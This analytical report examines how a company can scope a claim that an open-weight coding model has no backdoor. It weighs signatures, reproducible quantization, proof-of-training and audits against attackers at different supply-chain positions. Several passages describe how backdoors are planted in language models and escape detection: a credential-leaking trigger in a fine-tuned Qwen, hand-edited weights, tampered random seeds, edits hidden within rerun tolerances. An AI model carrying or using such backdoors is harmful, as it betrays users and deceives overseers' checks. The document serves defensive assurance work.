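A signature can't rule out a malicious signer, because a publisher can sign a backdoored model as easily as a clean one. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, proposes that model authors sign claims about a model's origin and the changes made to it, so that users can trust an author less if a claim turns out to be false. This might deter someone from lying about a licence or a dataset, but it is a weaker deterrent to planting a backdoor, because the attacker expects nobody to find it.

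### The hub author whom signing leaves in place

Signing is very good at excluding one attacker, the person who tampers with a popular model and uploads it again as the original. Detection also works best against that person, because the company can download the original and compare the two. A signature check is still worth having because it takes far less work than comparing activations, and it works even if the attacker edited the weights by hand or trained the backdoor to pass every known scan.

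F is a different kind of re-uploader because the company wants F's changes to the model. In an experiment also reported by Help Net Security, researchers at the security company ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented GPU to hide a backdoor in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. When they ran the model through OpenAI's coding tool Codex CLI, it handed over a project's credentials when the trigger appeared. A check against a signature from Alibaba would catch this file if somebody posted it as Alibaba's own, but not if they posted it under their own name as a version of Qwen improved for coding. The file would then be expected to differ from Alibaba's, and their own signature on it would be valid.

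According to Hugging Face (2026), authors like F, the individuals and small groups who compress, adapt and redistribute base models, now influence a meaningful part of what ordinary users can run. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that 7% of model downloads on Hugging Face go to models at least two adaptations away from the original. Two or more people in F's position may have modified each of these models, and a signature from the last of them is no evidence about the others.

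*Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments* (Scovetta, 2026) announced joint guidance that Microsoft and NVIDIA published in October 2026 for companies that run open-weight models. They advise companies to "establish provenance before behavior" (quoted in Help Net Security) by using signatures to confirm that the file they received is the file somebody published. Their reason is that "no volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves". They also advise companies to record the integrity of any unsigned model as an open risk.

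That advice suits a no-backdoor claim, since an open risk is an untested assumption that somebody has written down. But the company shouldn't close the entry just because a signature exists. A valid signature from F shows that nobody altered the file after F signed it, but it gives no evidence that F is honest.

Signatures are also far from universal. NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025. Signing was in a much worse state on Hugging Face when *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (Schorlemmer, Abu Ishgair and colleagues, 2024) examined it, before OMS existed. The hub had no policy on signing, and its signatures covered individual changes to a repository instead of the finished model, so a repository could mix signed and unsigned changes. Only 20.2% of the signatures were sound, and that figure does not measure how many models had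 one.

Industry and government bodies already recommended software signing at the time, but Schorlemmer and colleagues saw no effect on signing from new standards or well-publicised attacks. Requiring signatures did raise the rate. Nearly everything on Maven, a Java software registry that requires them, was signed. If models follow the same pattern, more official guidance will do little to increase signing until model hubs require it.

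A company also has to verify P's signature before citing it as evidence that nobody tampered with P's file. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026), a study of how open-source projects use models, found that code often fetches and loads models with no explicit security decision at that point.

### Repeating an intermediary's work

Some intermediaries claim to have made only a mechanical change, most commonly quantization, which stores each weight in fewer bits so that the model fits on a smaller machine. Whoever quantizes the model could also add a backdoor, and their signature on the result would not rule this out. But if the change is mechanical, the company can repeat it on P's signed weights and compare hashes. A match would show that the intermediary added nothing, however skilled or well informed they were.

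This kind of check is routine for ordinary software. More than 96% of the packages in one release of Debian, a version of Linux, come out identical when rebuilt from source. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, asked whether the same is possible for quantized models. They examined 198 of the most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories that use GGUF, a common format for these models. None recorded everything needed to repeat the quantization with certainty. GGUF has no field for the settings used to build the quantizing program, and no model description supplied them in full.

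Those settings matter because computers round their results. A processor can compute a·b + c with one rounding or two, depending on how the program was compiled. Quantization picks a scale for each small block of weights by trying several and keeping the best. When two scales are nearly tied, a difference in rounding can change which one is kept, and therefore which numbers are stored. Two honest people can therefore start from the same weights and produce different files.

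Liu and Tsai then tried to reproduce eight files made from four Qwen models with 0.8 to 7 billion parameters. Using only what the publisher had described, they matched one. When they added the publisher's exact choice of precision for each part of the model and fixed the rounding, they matched seven on ordinary PC processors and five on ARM processors. Fixing the rounding made no measurable difference to a model's quality. If the quantizer also published a few more details, this fix would let a company exclude a dishonest quantizer with near certainty.

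If repeating the quantization gives an exact match, that rules out only the quantizer as an attacker. An attacker can still craft the full-precision weights so that honest quantization brings out the harmful behaviour, and repeating it will reproduce the backdoor.

F's programming fine-tune is harder to repeat than a quantization. F would have to publish the data, code and settings, and few authors do. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites an earlier study of 159,000 models on Hugging Face, in which only 14% disclosed their training datasets. Even if F published everything, a rerun might not produce the same numbers. Liu and Tsai reran a much simpler computation, which passes a text through a 0.8-billion-parameter model and collects statistics about its weights. They used the publisher's text and the same version of the program, but none of the 186 sets of statistics matched exactly. The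 typical difference was about 0.0055%, which was enough to change 141 of the 335 blocks of weights in the quantized model.

But if the company has F's data, it can deploy the model from its own training run instead of F's model. F is then only a data contributor.

### Records for data contributors

For C, provenance evidence consists mostly of careful records. The company can hash each example when it arrives, record who supplied it, and keep the dataset under version control to log who made each later change and when. Before training, it can compare hashes to confirm that the run will use the same examples it screened. Without this check, someone with access to the storage could swap in a few others after the screening.

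These records also let the company use a limit on the number of poisoned examples. Suppose an audit shows that the pipeline tolerates 50. The company can exclude an outside contributor who supplied fewer than 50 examples only if it knows who supplied what. A vendor who collects examples from hundreds of freelancers would have to pass on records for each of them, with some assurance that one person hadn't signed up under several names.

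Delivery records don't show where the content came from. C's staff may have copied some examples from public web pages or generated them with another model. In the environment attack from *Malice in Agentland*, even a perfect log would list only the company's own engineers. The company should therefore record the pages and tools behind each example and who delivered it. C could sign a statement that its staff wrote everything themselves, but the exclusion would then depend on C's honesty, which the company was trying not to assume.

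### Checking how a model was trained

The obvious request to make of P and T is that they disclose their training data and code. Researchers at F5 Labs, quoted by Help Net Security, studied Chinese open-weight models and say that most come without their training data, and that nothing guarantees the integrity of the training pipeline. Publishing the data and code would let outsiders examine them, but it wouldn't show that P had used that data, or only that data, to make the weights.

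*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) points to "proof of training" as a way to establish trust along a complicated supply chain. In one form of it, the trainer saves the weights at regular intervals and records the data and settings used in between. A checker picks some of the intervals, repeats the training from one saved copy to the next, and compares the results. If m of the N intervals are dishonest and the checker tests k at random, the chance of testing a dishonest one is about

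1 − (1 − m/N)ᵏ.

With 10,000 intervals, of which 100 are dishonest, the checker needs about 300 tests for a 95% chance of catching at least one, which means repeating 3% of the original run's computation. If T made one edit by hand, only one interval is dishonest, and the checker would have to repeat 95% of the training for the same chance. The checker could start with the intervals in which the weights moved most, but T could keep the edit small.

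Honest reruns may differ slightly, so the checker also has to decide how much difference to accept. T could then hide an edit within that tolerance. Liu and Tsai measured this for quantization. When they allowed for the variation between honest builds, random changes to up to about 0.2% of the weights could go unnoticed, and an edit aimed at particular weights escaped their statistical test. Exact comparison would avoid the problem, but the files they reproduced exactly came from a step that runs on an ordinary processor, on models of no more than 7 billion parameters, which is a much smaller task than repeating a pretraining run.

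Even if the check worked perfectly, T would still be a possible attacker, though one much easier for the company to deal with. The check would confirm that T trained honestly on a particular dataset, which could still contain poison. T could then plant a backdoor only through the data, as a data contributor could, but would control all of the data instead of some of it. The company would hold that data and could screen it, and Kaneko's theorem would apply to any trigger rule introduced through the labels.

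T could also have tampered with the random numbers, the route that leaves even a full reading of the weights uninformative. Repeating the run with T's numbers would reproduce the backdoor. The company can prevent this by fixing the numbers itself:

1. T hands over the hashes of the data, the code and the network design.
2. The company picks a random seed and sends it to T.
3. T generates every random number in the run from that seed, using a public method.

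The data and design have to be fixed before the trainer learns the seed, because a trainer who knew it in advance could adjust them to suit it. If outsiders also need to be sure that the company didn't choose a convenient seed, T and the company can each contribute half. T sends a hash of its half first, so that neither can choose its half to suit the other's.

This makes the known attack easy to exclude. In the random-features construction, the tampered layer never changes during training, so the company can regenerate it from the seed and compare it with the one T delivered, without repeating any training. When every layer changes during training, only the starting weights are this easy to check.

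Attested hardware could let the company avoid repeating the run. A trusted execution environment is a processor that signs a statement of which program it ran on which inputs. In principle, T's machines could sign the hashes of the data, code, seed and final weights, and the company would check the signature. Suppliers so far offer less than this. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the Weight Custody Manifest from the company OPAQUE, which is meant to control where finished weights can run. Its public demonstration uses synthetic evidence instead of real chips. Even on real chips, the manifest would help against tampering after release but would not show how P or T had trained the model.

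An honest organisation can also employ a dishonest engineer. RAND, an American research organisation, lists controls on stored weights, such as isolating the storage from outside access and regularly scanning the systems that manage it. These reduce the number of people who could tamper with a finished model. They protect less against an engineer who runs the training. To guard against that engineer, P would need something like a rule that a second person reviews every change to the code and data. The company can't see from outside whether P follows such rules, so it has to rely on P's word or an auditor's.

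### Finding out whether P was the first supplier

Cisco's *Models Don't Have Passports* (2026) points out that a publisher's name identifies who released a model, but not necessarily everything that went into it. If P built its model on another publisher's weights, the claim has to exclude that publisher too.

The company can test whether two models are related. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026) describes a free tool that compares two models' configurations and structure before loading any weights, and classifies them as related if their architecture specifications are identical. Such a match is only a reason to look further, since two publishers could train the same design independently. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* also mentions statistical tests for whether two models were trained independently.

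The company can use a lineage test to determine whom to name in its claim. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) warns that knowing where a model came from doesn't prove that it behaves well. Strange output also doesn't identify who made the model or what they intended.

### Where trust ends

The computer scientist Ken Thompson described the underlying problem in a 1984 lecture, which Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) applies to AI models. He described a compiler (the program that turns source code into working software) that someone had modified to secretly insert a backdoor into every program it compiled, including new versions of itself. The backdoor persisted even though nobody could find it in the source code. Trusting a program therefore requires trusting everything that went into building it.

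The company faces the same regress, and each kind of evidence stops it at a different party. With a signature, the company must trust the publisher who signed. With attested hardware, it must trust the manufacturer, who put the signing keys in the chips. If an auditor watches P's training or repeats parts of it, the company must trust the auditor and the auditor's software and machines.

Leaving out some of these attackers is easier to justify than leaving out others. P profits from the model and knows exactly how the company will check it. An auditor with no stake in the model has less reason to lie, and if two auditors work separately on different hardware, a false result can stand only if both are dishonest or compromised. Debian relies on this idea when independent groups rebuild its packages. Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, wants a similar system for AI, in which developers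 let outsiders validate their data, filtering and training.

Such audits would have to happen during training or soon after, while the records still exist. If P has already released a base model with only a signature, the company can exclude anyone who might have altered the file since P signed it, but it can only declare that it trusts P.

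## How should the scoped claim be written?

If the company can only declare that it trusts P, readers of the claim need to see that declaration. Safety engineers and security evaluators already have standard places for such statements, and the company can borrow from both.

### Scope in Goal Structuring Notation

Goal Structuring Notation has three elements that an author can attach to a claim without offering them as evidence. SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines them as follows:

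- Context defines or limits the scope of the claim. "This claim is about the weights file with the following hash" is context.
- An assumption, which the argument leaves unsupported, restricts the claim to the case where the assumption is true. "P planted no backdoor" is an assumption.
- A justification explains why the author included the claim or worded it in a particular way. It doesn't change what the claim means. "We scanned the adapted model because fine-tuning can activate a dormant backdoor" is a justification.

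Context and assumptions apply to the entire argument below the point where the author attaches them. If the company attaches the assumption "P planted no backdoor" to its top-level claim, it doesn't have to repeat the assumption beside every scan result. But someone who receives only the page of scan results won't see it.

An exclusion belongs in the claim itself, but it is easy to put it in a justification by mistake. For example, "We did not test for backdoors from P because P is a reputable publisher" reads as a reason for choosing a method. It doesn't change what the claim means, so the claim would still cover P, with no evidence for that part.

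The choice between context and assumption also changes the company's claim. "Neither C nor F planted a backdoor in this file" covers only two attackers and can be true even if P is malicious. "This file contains no backdoor" is wider and needs an assumption about P. Engineers who use the assistant will want the wider claim, but the evidence is about the narrower one. The company should write both, so that readers can see where the claims rely on assumptions.

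The standard's example of an assumption also applies to backdoors. In it, an author argues that a system is safe because its designers have eliminated every hazard, and assumes that they have identified all the credible hazards. An author who argues that a network has no backdoor by considering each attacker in turn similarly assumes that the list of attackers is complete. A compromised training library that was missing from the list would invalidate the argument.

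The notation marks a claim that the author has not yet argued with a hollow diamond. The company could use this mark for a claim about the people who contributed to P's data if it expects P to publish figures on how much poison its training tolerates. In the notation's machine-readable form, SCSC represents an assumption as a claim marked "assumed", so a program could list every assumption in a large argument. SCSC warns that using the notation does not establish that a claim is true.

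### Threats and assumptions in Common Criteria

Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as operating systems and electronic passports. An evaluation's "security target" is a document that describes the product and the security problem it addresses. In the outline by the security company atsec (2024), the description of that problem has separate headings for threats, organisational policies and assumptions.

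Common Criteria's *CC:2022* (2022) defines a threat as an agent's harmful action on something of value. Whoever writes the threat can describe the agent by expertise, resources, opportunity and motivation. For example, "F, who can fine-tune models but doesn't know the company's tests, hides a backdoor in the coding assistant" would fit this definition. But evaluators take assumptions to be true, and these are "not tested in any way".

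Authors can make assumptions only about the product's surroundings, such as a locked room or a trained administrator. They cannot assume anything about how the product itself behaves, because a vendor could then pass the evaluation by assuming the result. Under the same rule, the company could not write "we assume that the model has no backdoor". "P planted no backdoor" is about a supplier's actions, but it comes close to breaking the rule because P's work is inside the file that the company is evaluating.

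When the evidence needed to evaluate a third-party component is unavailable, the Common Criteria procedure is to treat the component as part of the product's surroundings and record, as an objective, that it must work as intended. This would suit an assistant made of P's untouched weights and a separate adapter, because the company could evaluate the adapter as the product. But the company's assistant is a single file that mixes the work of P, F and C, so the closest equivalent is to make the narrower claim about what C and F added and deal with P on a separate line.

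Two more of the standard's rules are worth copying. The first requires every assumption to have at least one objective that upholds it. If the author assumes that administrators know how to run the product, for example, someone has to train them. An assumption about P should likewise come with something for the company to do, such as verifying P's signature or asking for an audit. The second rule lets evaluators flag an assumption as unrealistic for that type of product, even though they don't test it.

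### What AI safety-case methods provide

A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Several groups have adapted safety cases to AI, mostly to address accidents or misuse.

*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) presents AMLAS, a method with six stages, from setting the scope to deploying the model. Each stage has an argument pattern that developers fill in with their own details. The method is mainly meant for traditional machine learning, not large language models. Its worked example is a road-sign detector that might miss a stop sign or confuse a 30 mph sign with a 60 mph one, the same kind of failure that the BadNets backdoor caused. One stage is for testing the model on inputs that were absent from its training data, but those inputs would include the attacker's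 sticker only if a tester thought of adding it. For a no-backdoor claim, the records and screens that concern C would fit naturally in the training-data stage.

In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) include AMLAS in a larger scheme that combines arguments about ethics, the wider system, models built for one purpose and general-purpose models. The evidence for general-purpose models comes mainly from evaluations, independent audits and red teaming. When these examine only the finished model, they produce detection evidence, which cannot cover P or T. Habli and colleagues observe that recent safety cases for the most capable models concentrate on "bad actors" who misuse a model's capabilities, for instance to produce bioweapons. A supplier who plants a backdoor is a different kind of bad actor, who tampers with the model before the user receives it.

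*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) classifies the claims, arguments and evidence used in AI safety cases and offers templates for combining them. It points out that a third party may update a model without notice, so the system in use may no longer be the one that was assessed. The company should reassess its claim after any such update. But checking for updates won't reveal a backdoor that was in the supplier's model from the start.

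All three methods can help the company organise its argument, but it still has to decide which attackers to consider, because a list of hazards includes a malicious supplier only if somebody adds one.

### The claim for the coding assistant

The following claim is for the main version of the example, in which the company did the last round of training itself. The file details, dates and job titles are invented.

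> The weights file of coding assistant 3.2 (SHA-256 hash beginning 9f41c7) contains no backdoor that C or F planted by the methods in the first table. If every assumption in the second table also holds, the file contains no backdoor from anyone. Both statements are subject to the error rates of the tests and cover only this file, not the software or machines that run it.

| Attacker covered | Methods covered | Evidence |
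|---|---|---|
| C, and anyone whose examples C passed on | Rare trigger phrases paired with text that doesn't belong in the answer | A screen of all 5,000 examples, and hashes showing that training used only those that passed |
| F, and anyone who contributed to F's data | Fine-tuning on examples, many of which pair a fixed phrase with a set reply or insecure code | Trigger scans of F's file and the finished file, and a comparison of F's file with P's original |

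| Assumption | Support | Owner | Reopen the claim if |
|---|---|---|---|
| C's data contained no other kind of poison | C's contract. The company has kept the data for later searches | Head of data | Someone discovers a trigger, or a better screen appears |
| F used no other method, such as editing weights by hand | None | Head of model security | A test for another method appears |
| F did not train the model to pass the tests | A public log shows that F's file existed in January 2026, before researchers published the tests | Head of model security | F turns out to have known about the tests early |
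| P planted no backdoor | The company's trust in P. P's signature excludes only people who changed the file after P signed it | Chief security officer | P reports a rogue employee, or someone finds a backdoor in another model built on P's |
| Nobody poisoned P's training data | None. P has not published how much poison its training tolerates | Chief security officer | P publishes that figure, or someone finds poison in a dataset that P used |
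| Nobody held T's position | Logs of the company's own training run | Head of engineering | The logs turn out to be incomplete |
| Nobody else tampered with the file, including the company's engineers and the developers of its training software | A second person reviewed every change, and the installed packages match the official ones | Head of engineering | An attacker turns out to have controlled a package or a staff account |

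The assumptions about C and F are deliberately broad. If the company had assumed only that F didn't edit weights by hand, the claim would have a gap, because F might have used a voice as the trigger or put the trigger in very few examples. Adding "no other method" closes the gap but makes the assumption harder to believe.

The tables show that the claim is weakest on the backdoor the company fears most, which makes the assistant write insecure code. If C's examples contain plausible code with subtle security holes, the claim rules them out only by assumption, because the screen has worked well only on text that is out of place. For F, the claim covers insecure code, but the scanner's record there comes from six models with one trigger. The company should state the number of models alongside the claim.

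When something in the last column happens, the owner of that assumption has to find more support for the assumption or withdraw the claim. The owner should be someone at the company, even when only an outsider can settle the question. For example, only P can measure how much poison its training tolerates, but someone at the company has to keep asking P for the figure.

The claim no longer applies if the weights change in any way, including through further fine-tuning, because the new file has a different hash. A claim may also need review after an incident, even if the file hasn't changed. After a cybersecurity incident involving its model Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that its audits before release "did not warn us" of misalignment that severe, and it added tests for the behaviour involved. That incident was not a backdoor, but a company that learned its tests had missed something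 similar would have to review every claim that relied on them.

### What goes wrong without the scope

An unscoped version might read: "Our security team scanned the coding assistant and found no backdoors. The assistant is free of backdoors." The first sentence may be true, but the second doesn't follow from it.

Let B be the set of all backdoors that anyone could have planted in the file, and D the set that the scan would detect. A clean scan shows that the file contains nothing from D. To conclude that it contains nothing from B, the company needs

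B ⊆ D,

which means that the scan would detect every backdoor anyone could have planted. The unscoped version relies on this premise without stating it. The premise is false, since P or T could plant backdoors that the scan would miss, and so could F by editing weights.

The scoped claim doesn't need that premise. It relies on the scan to cover the backdoors in D and assumes that nobody planted a backdoor outside D. Some of those assumptions may be false too, but a reader can see them and reject the one about P while still accepting what the scan shows about F.

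Adding "to the best of our knowledge" to the unscoped claim would not fix it, because readers would learn that the company may be wrong but not which suppliers it checked.

### How much risk a clean scan removes

An example with invented numbers shows how much a reader can miss when a claim leaves out its scope. Suppose a buyer gets a coding assistant from a reseller whose records are so poor that a backdoor could have come from any of the four positions. The buyer estimates a 1% chance that an attacker in each position planted one and, for simplicity, assumes that at most one of them did. The total chance of a backdoor is then 4%.

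The buyer runs a scan that misses 12% of backdoors from the checkpoint fine-tuner, about the rate at which Microsoft's scanner missed fixed replies in its tests. The scan never detects backdoors from the other three positions, and it never raises a false alarm. If it comes back clean, the chance that the model still has a backdoor is

(0.03 + 0.12 × 0.01) / (0.96 + 0.03 + 0.12 × 0.01) = 0.0312 / 0.9912 ≈ 3.1%.

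| Position | Before the scan | After a clean scan | After a clean scan that misses nothing from F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data contributor (C) | 1% | 1.01% | 1.01% |
| Checkpoint fine-tuner (F) | 1% | 0.12% | 0% |
| Base-model supplier (P) | 1% | 1.01% | 1.01% |
| Training controller (T) | 1% | 1.01% | 1.01% |
| Total | 4% | 3.15% | 3.03% |

The clean scan makes it less likely that F planted a backdoor, and so slightly more likely that C, P or T did. The narrower claim, "F planted no backdoor", now has about a 1 in 830 chance of being wrong, while "the model has no backdoor" has about a 1 in 32 chance, so the scan supports the narrower claim much better.

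Perfecting the scanner would lower the total by only about 0.12 percentage points. If the buyer instead obtained records proving that nobody had held T's position, the total after a clean scan would fall to about 2.1%, even with the imperfect scanner. A buyer with a limited budget would do better to spend it on those records than on a better scan for F.

This conclusion depends on the invented probabilities. If the buyer gave F a 10% chance and each of the others 1%, a clean scan would cut the total from 13% to about 4.6%, and scanning would be well worth the money. Those probabilities could be realistic for a model that an anonymous author posted on a hub. Treating the four positions as independent, instead of allowing at most one backdoor, would change the totals in the table by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

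### Two objections to exclusions

The company's claim assumes that P planted nothing because the company's evidence doesn't rule out a backdoor from P. This assumption is not a reason to think P honest. A reader who thought before reading the claim that there was a 1% chance of such a backdoor should still think so afterwards. P had more power over the model than C or F and could have hidden a backdoor best, so a critic could fairly say that the company had assumed the problem away if it treated the assumption as evidence of P's honesty.

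The company could still misuse exclusions, for example by excluding F to avoid comparing F's file with P's original. Common Criteria lets authors move a third-party component out of the evaluation when the evidence about it is unavailable. Similarly, the company should exclude an attacker only if it has no adequate way to check them. The company might also advertise an assistant with "no backdoors" and put the assumptions in an appendix. The headline should be the narrower claim about C and F, because the evidence supports only that claim.

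Other critics might complain that the company has named too many attackers. If it lists the people who contributed to P's data, it seems it should also list the chip manufacturer, the compiler's developers and everyone they relied on. A claim with hundreds of exclusions would be useless, and lawyers might welcome the exclusions because they would leave the company responsible for very little.

The company can keep the list short by grouping attackers. Common Criteria allows an author to describe the agents behind a threat by type or group instead of individually. Two attackers need separate lines only if the company has different grounds for excluding them, or if different people are responsible for the assumptions. The chip manufacturer and the compiler's authors can share the last line of the second table. P and the contributors to its data need separate lines, because P could be honest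 and still have trained on poisoned pages.

Naming an excluded attacker also helps the people deciding how to use the assistant. They can add safeguards that work no matter who planted a backdoor, such as reviewing the code the assistant writes and limiting the systems it can reach. If the claim didn't mention that attacker, they might drop those safeguards because the model had passed a scan.

### How Anthropic words its exclusions

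Anthropic publishes reports on the risk that its Claude models will commit sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own. These reports are not no-backdoor claims, but they have to address tampering because a backdoor could make a model act harmfully.

In a pilot report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) left out threats where "intentional harmful actions by humans play a central role". It is unclear whether this excludes backdoors, because somebody who poisons training data acts intentionally, but the model may cause harm long afterwards with no human involved. A list of attackers by position would have made clear whether the report covers a poisoned model.

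The pilot report was much clearer about which models it covered. Anthropic included Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, excluded Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, and gave the conditions under which the report would apply to a later model. Anthropic also stated that the report's evidence ran to August 20, 2025. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the report and agreed that the risk was low for the two included models. Because Anthropic had defined the scope, METR could extend its agreement to any other model within it.

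Anthropic chose the name "risk report" over "safety case" to show that it was describing the existing level of risk, not arguing that it had met a level set in advance. It gave no numerical probability because its staff did not think they understood the routes to harm well enough to agree on one.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, assessed the company's activities as a whole instead of a single model. The company expected to publish a new report every three to six months. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) covered a later edition, published on August 14. A regular schedule makes it less likely that a claim will go out of date unnoticed. A no-backdoor claim also needs to name events that would reopen it between editions, because someone might discover a trigger the day after publication.

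Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026), about Claude Mythos Preview, has the wording closest to a scoped claim. It argues that the good record of Anthropic's earlier models is some evidence about the new one. It also acknowledges that data poisoning, or other deliberate corruption of the training data, could make a new model behave very differently from earlier ones. Anthropic has measures against most such attacks, but says "we cannot rule them out definitively".

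This admission is in the right place, next to the argument that would be weaker if someone had tampered with the data. But it treats everyone who could corrupt the data as one group, from a stranger who edits web pages to an employee who selects training examples. The phrase "most such attacks" also doesn't identify the exceptions. Anthropic rates the overall risk as "very low, but higher than for previous models", and readers can't tell how much of that rating depends on a judgement that poisoning is unlikely.

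Elsewhere in the update, Anthropic gives a backdoor from poisoned data as an example of misalignment that should leave detectable signs in the training data or training environments. That expectation is reasonable for behaviour that training rewards by accident, but less reasonable when an attacker is trying to hide the poisoning, since the screens in *Phantom Transfer* could not separate poisoned answers from clean ones.

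Three days after publishing the update, Anthropic clarified that some passages were about failures similar to those it had already found, not every future alignment risk. It recorded the edit in a dated changelog. The company should also record and date changes to its own claim, because someone who approved the assistant under an earlier wording needs to know if the scope has since narrowed.
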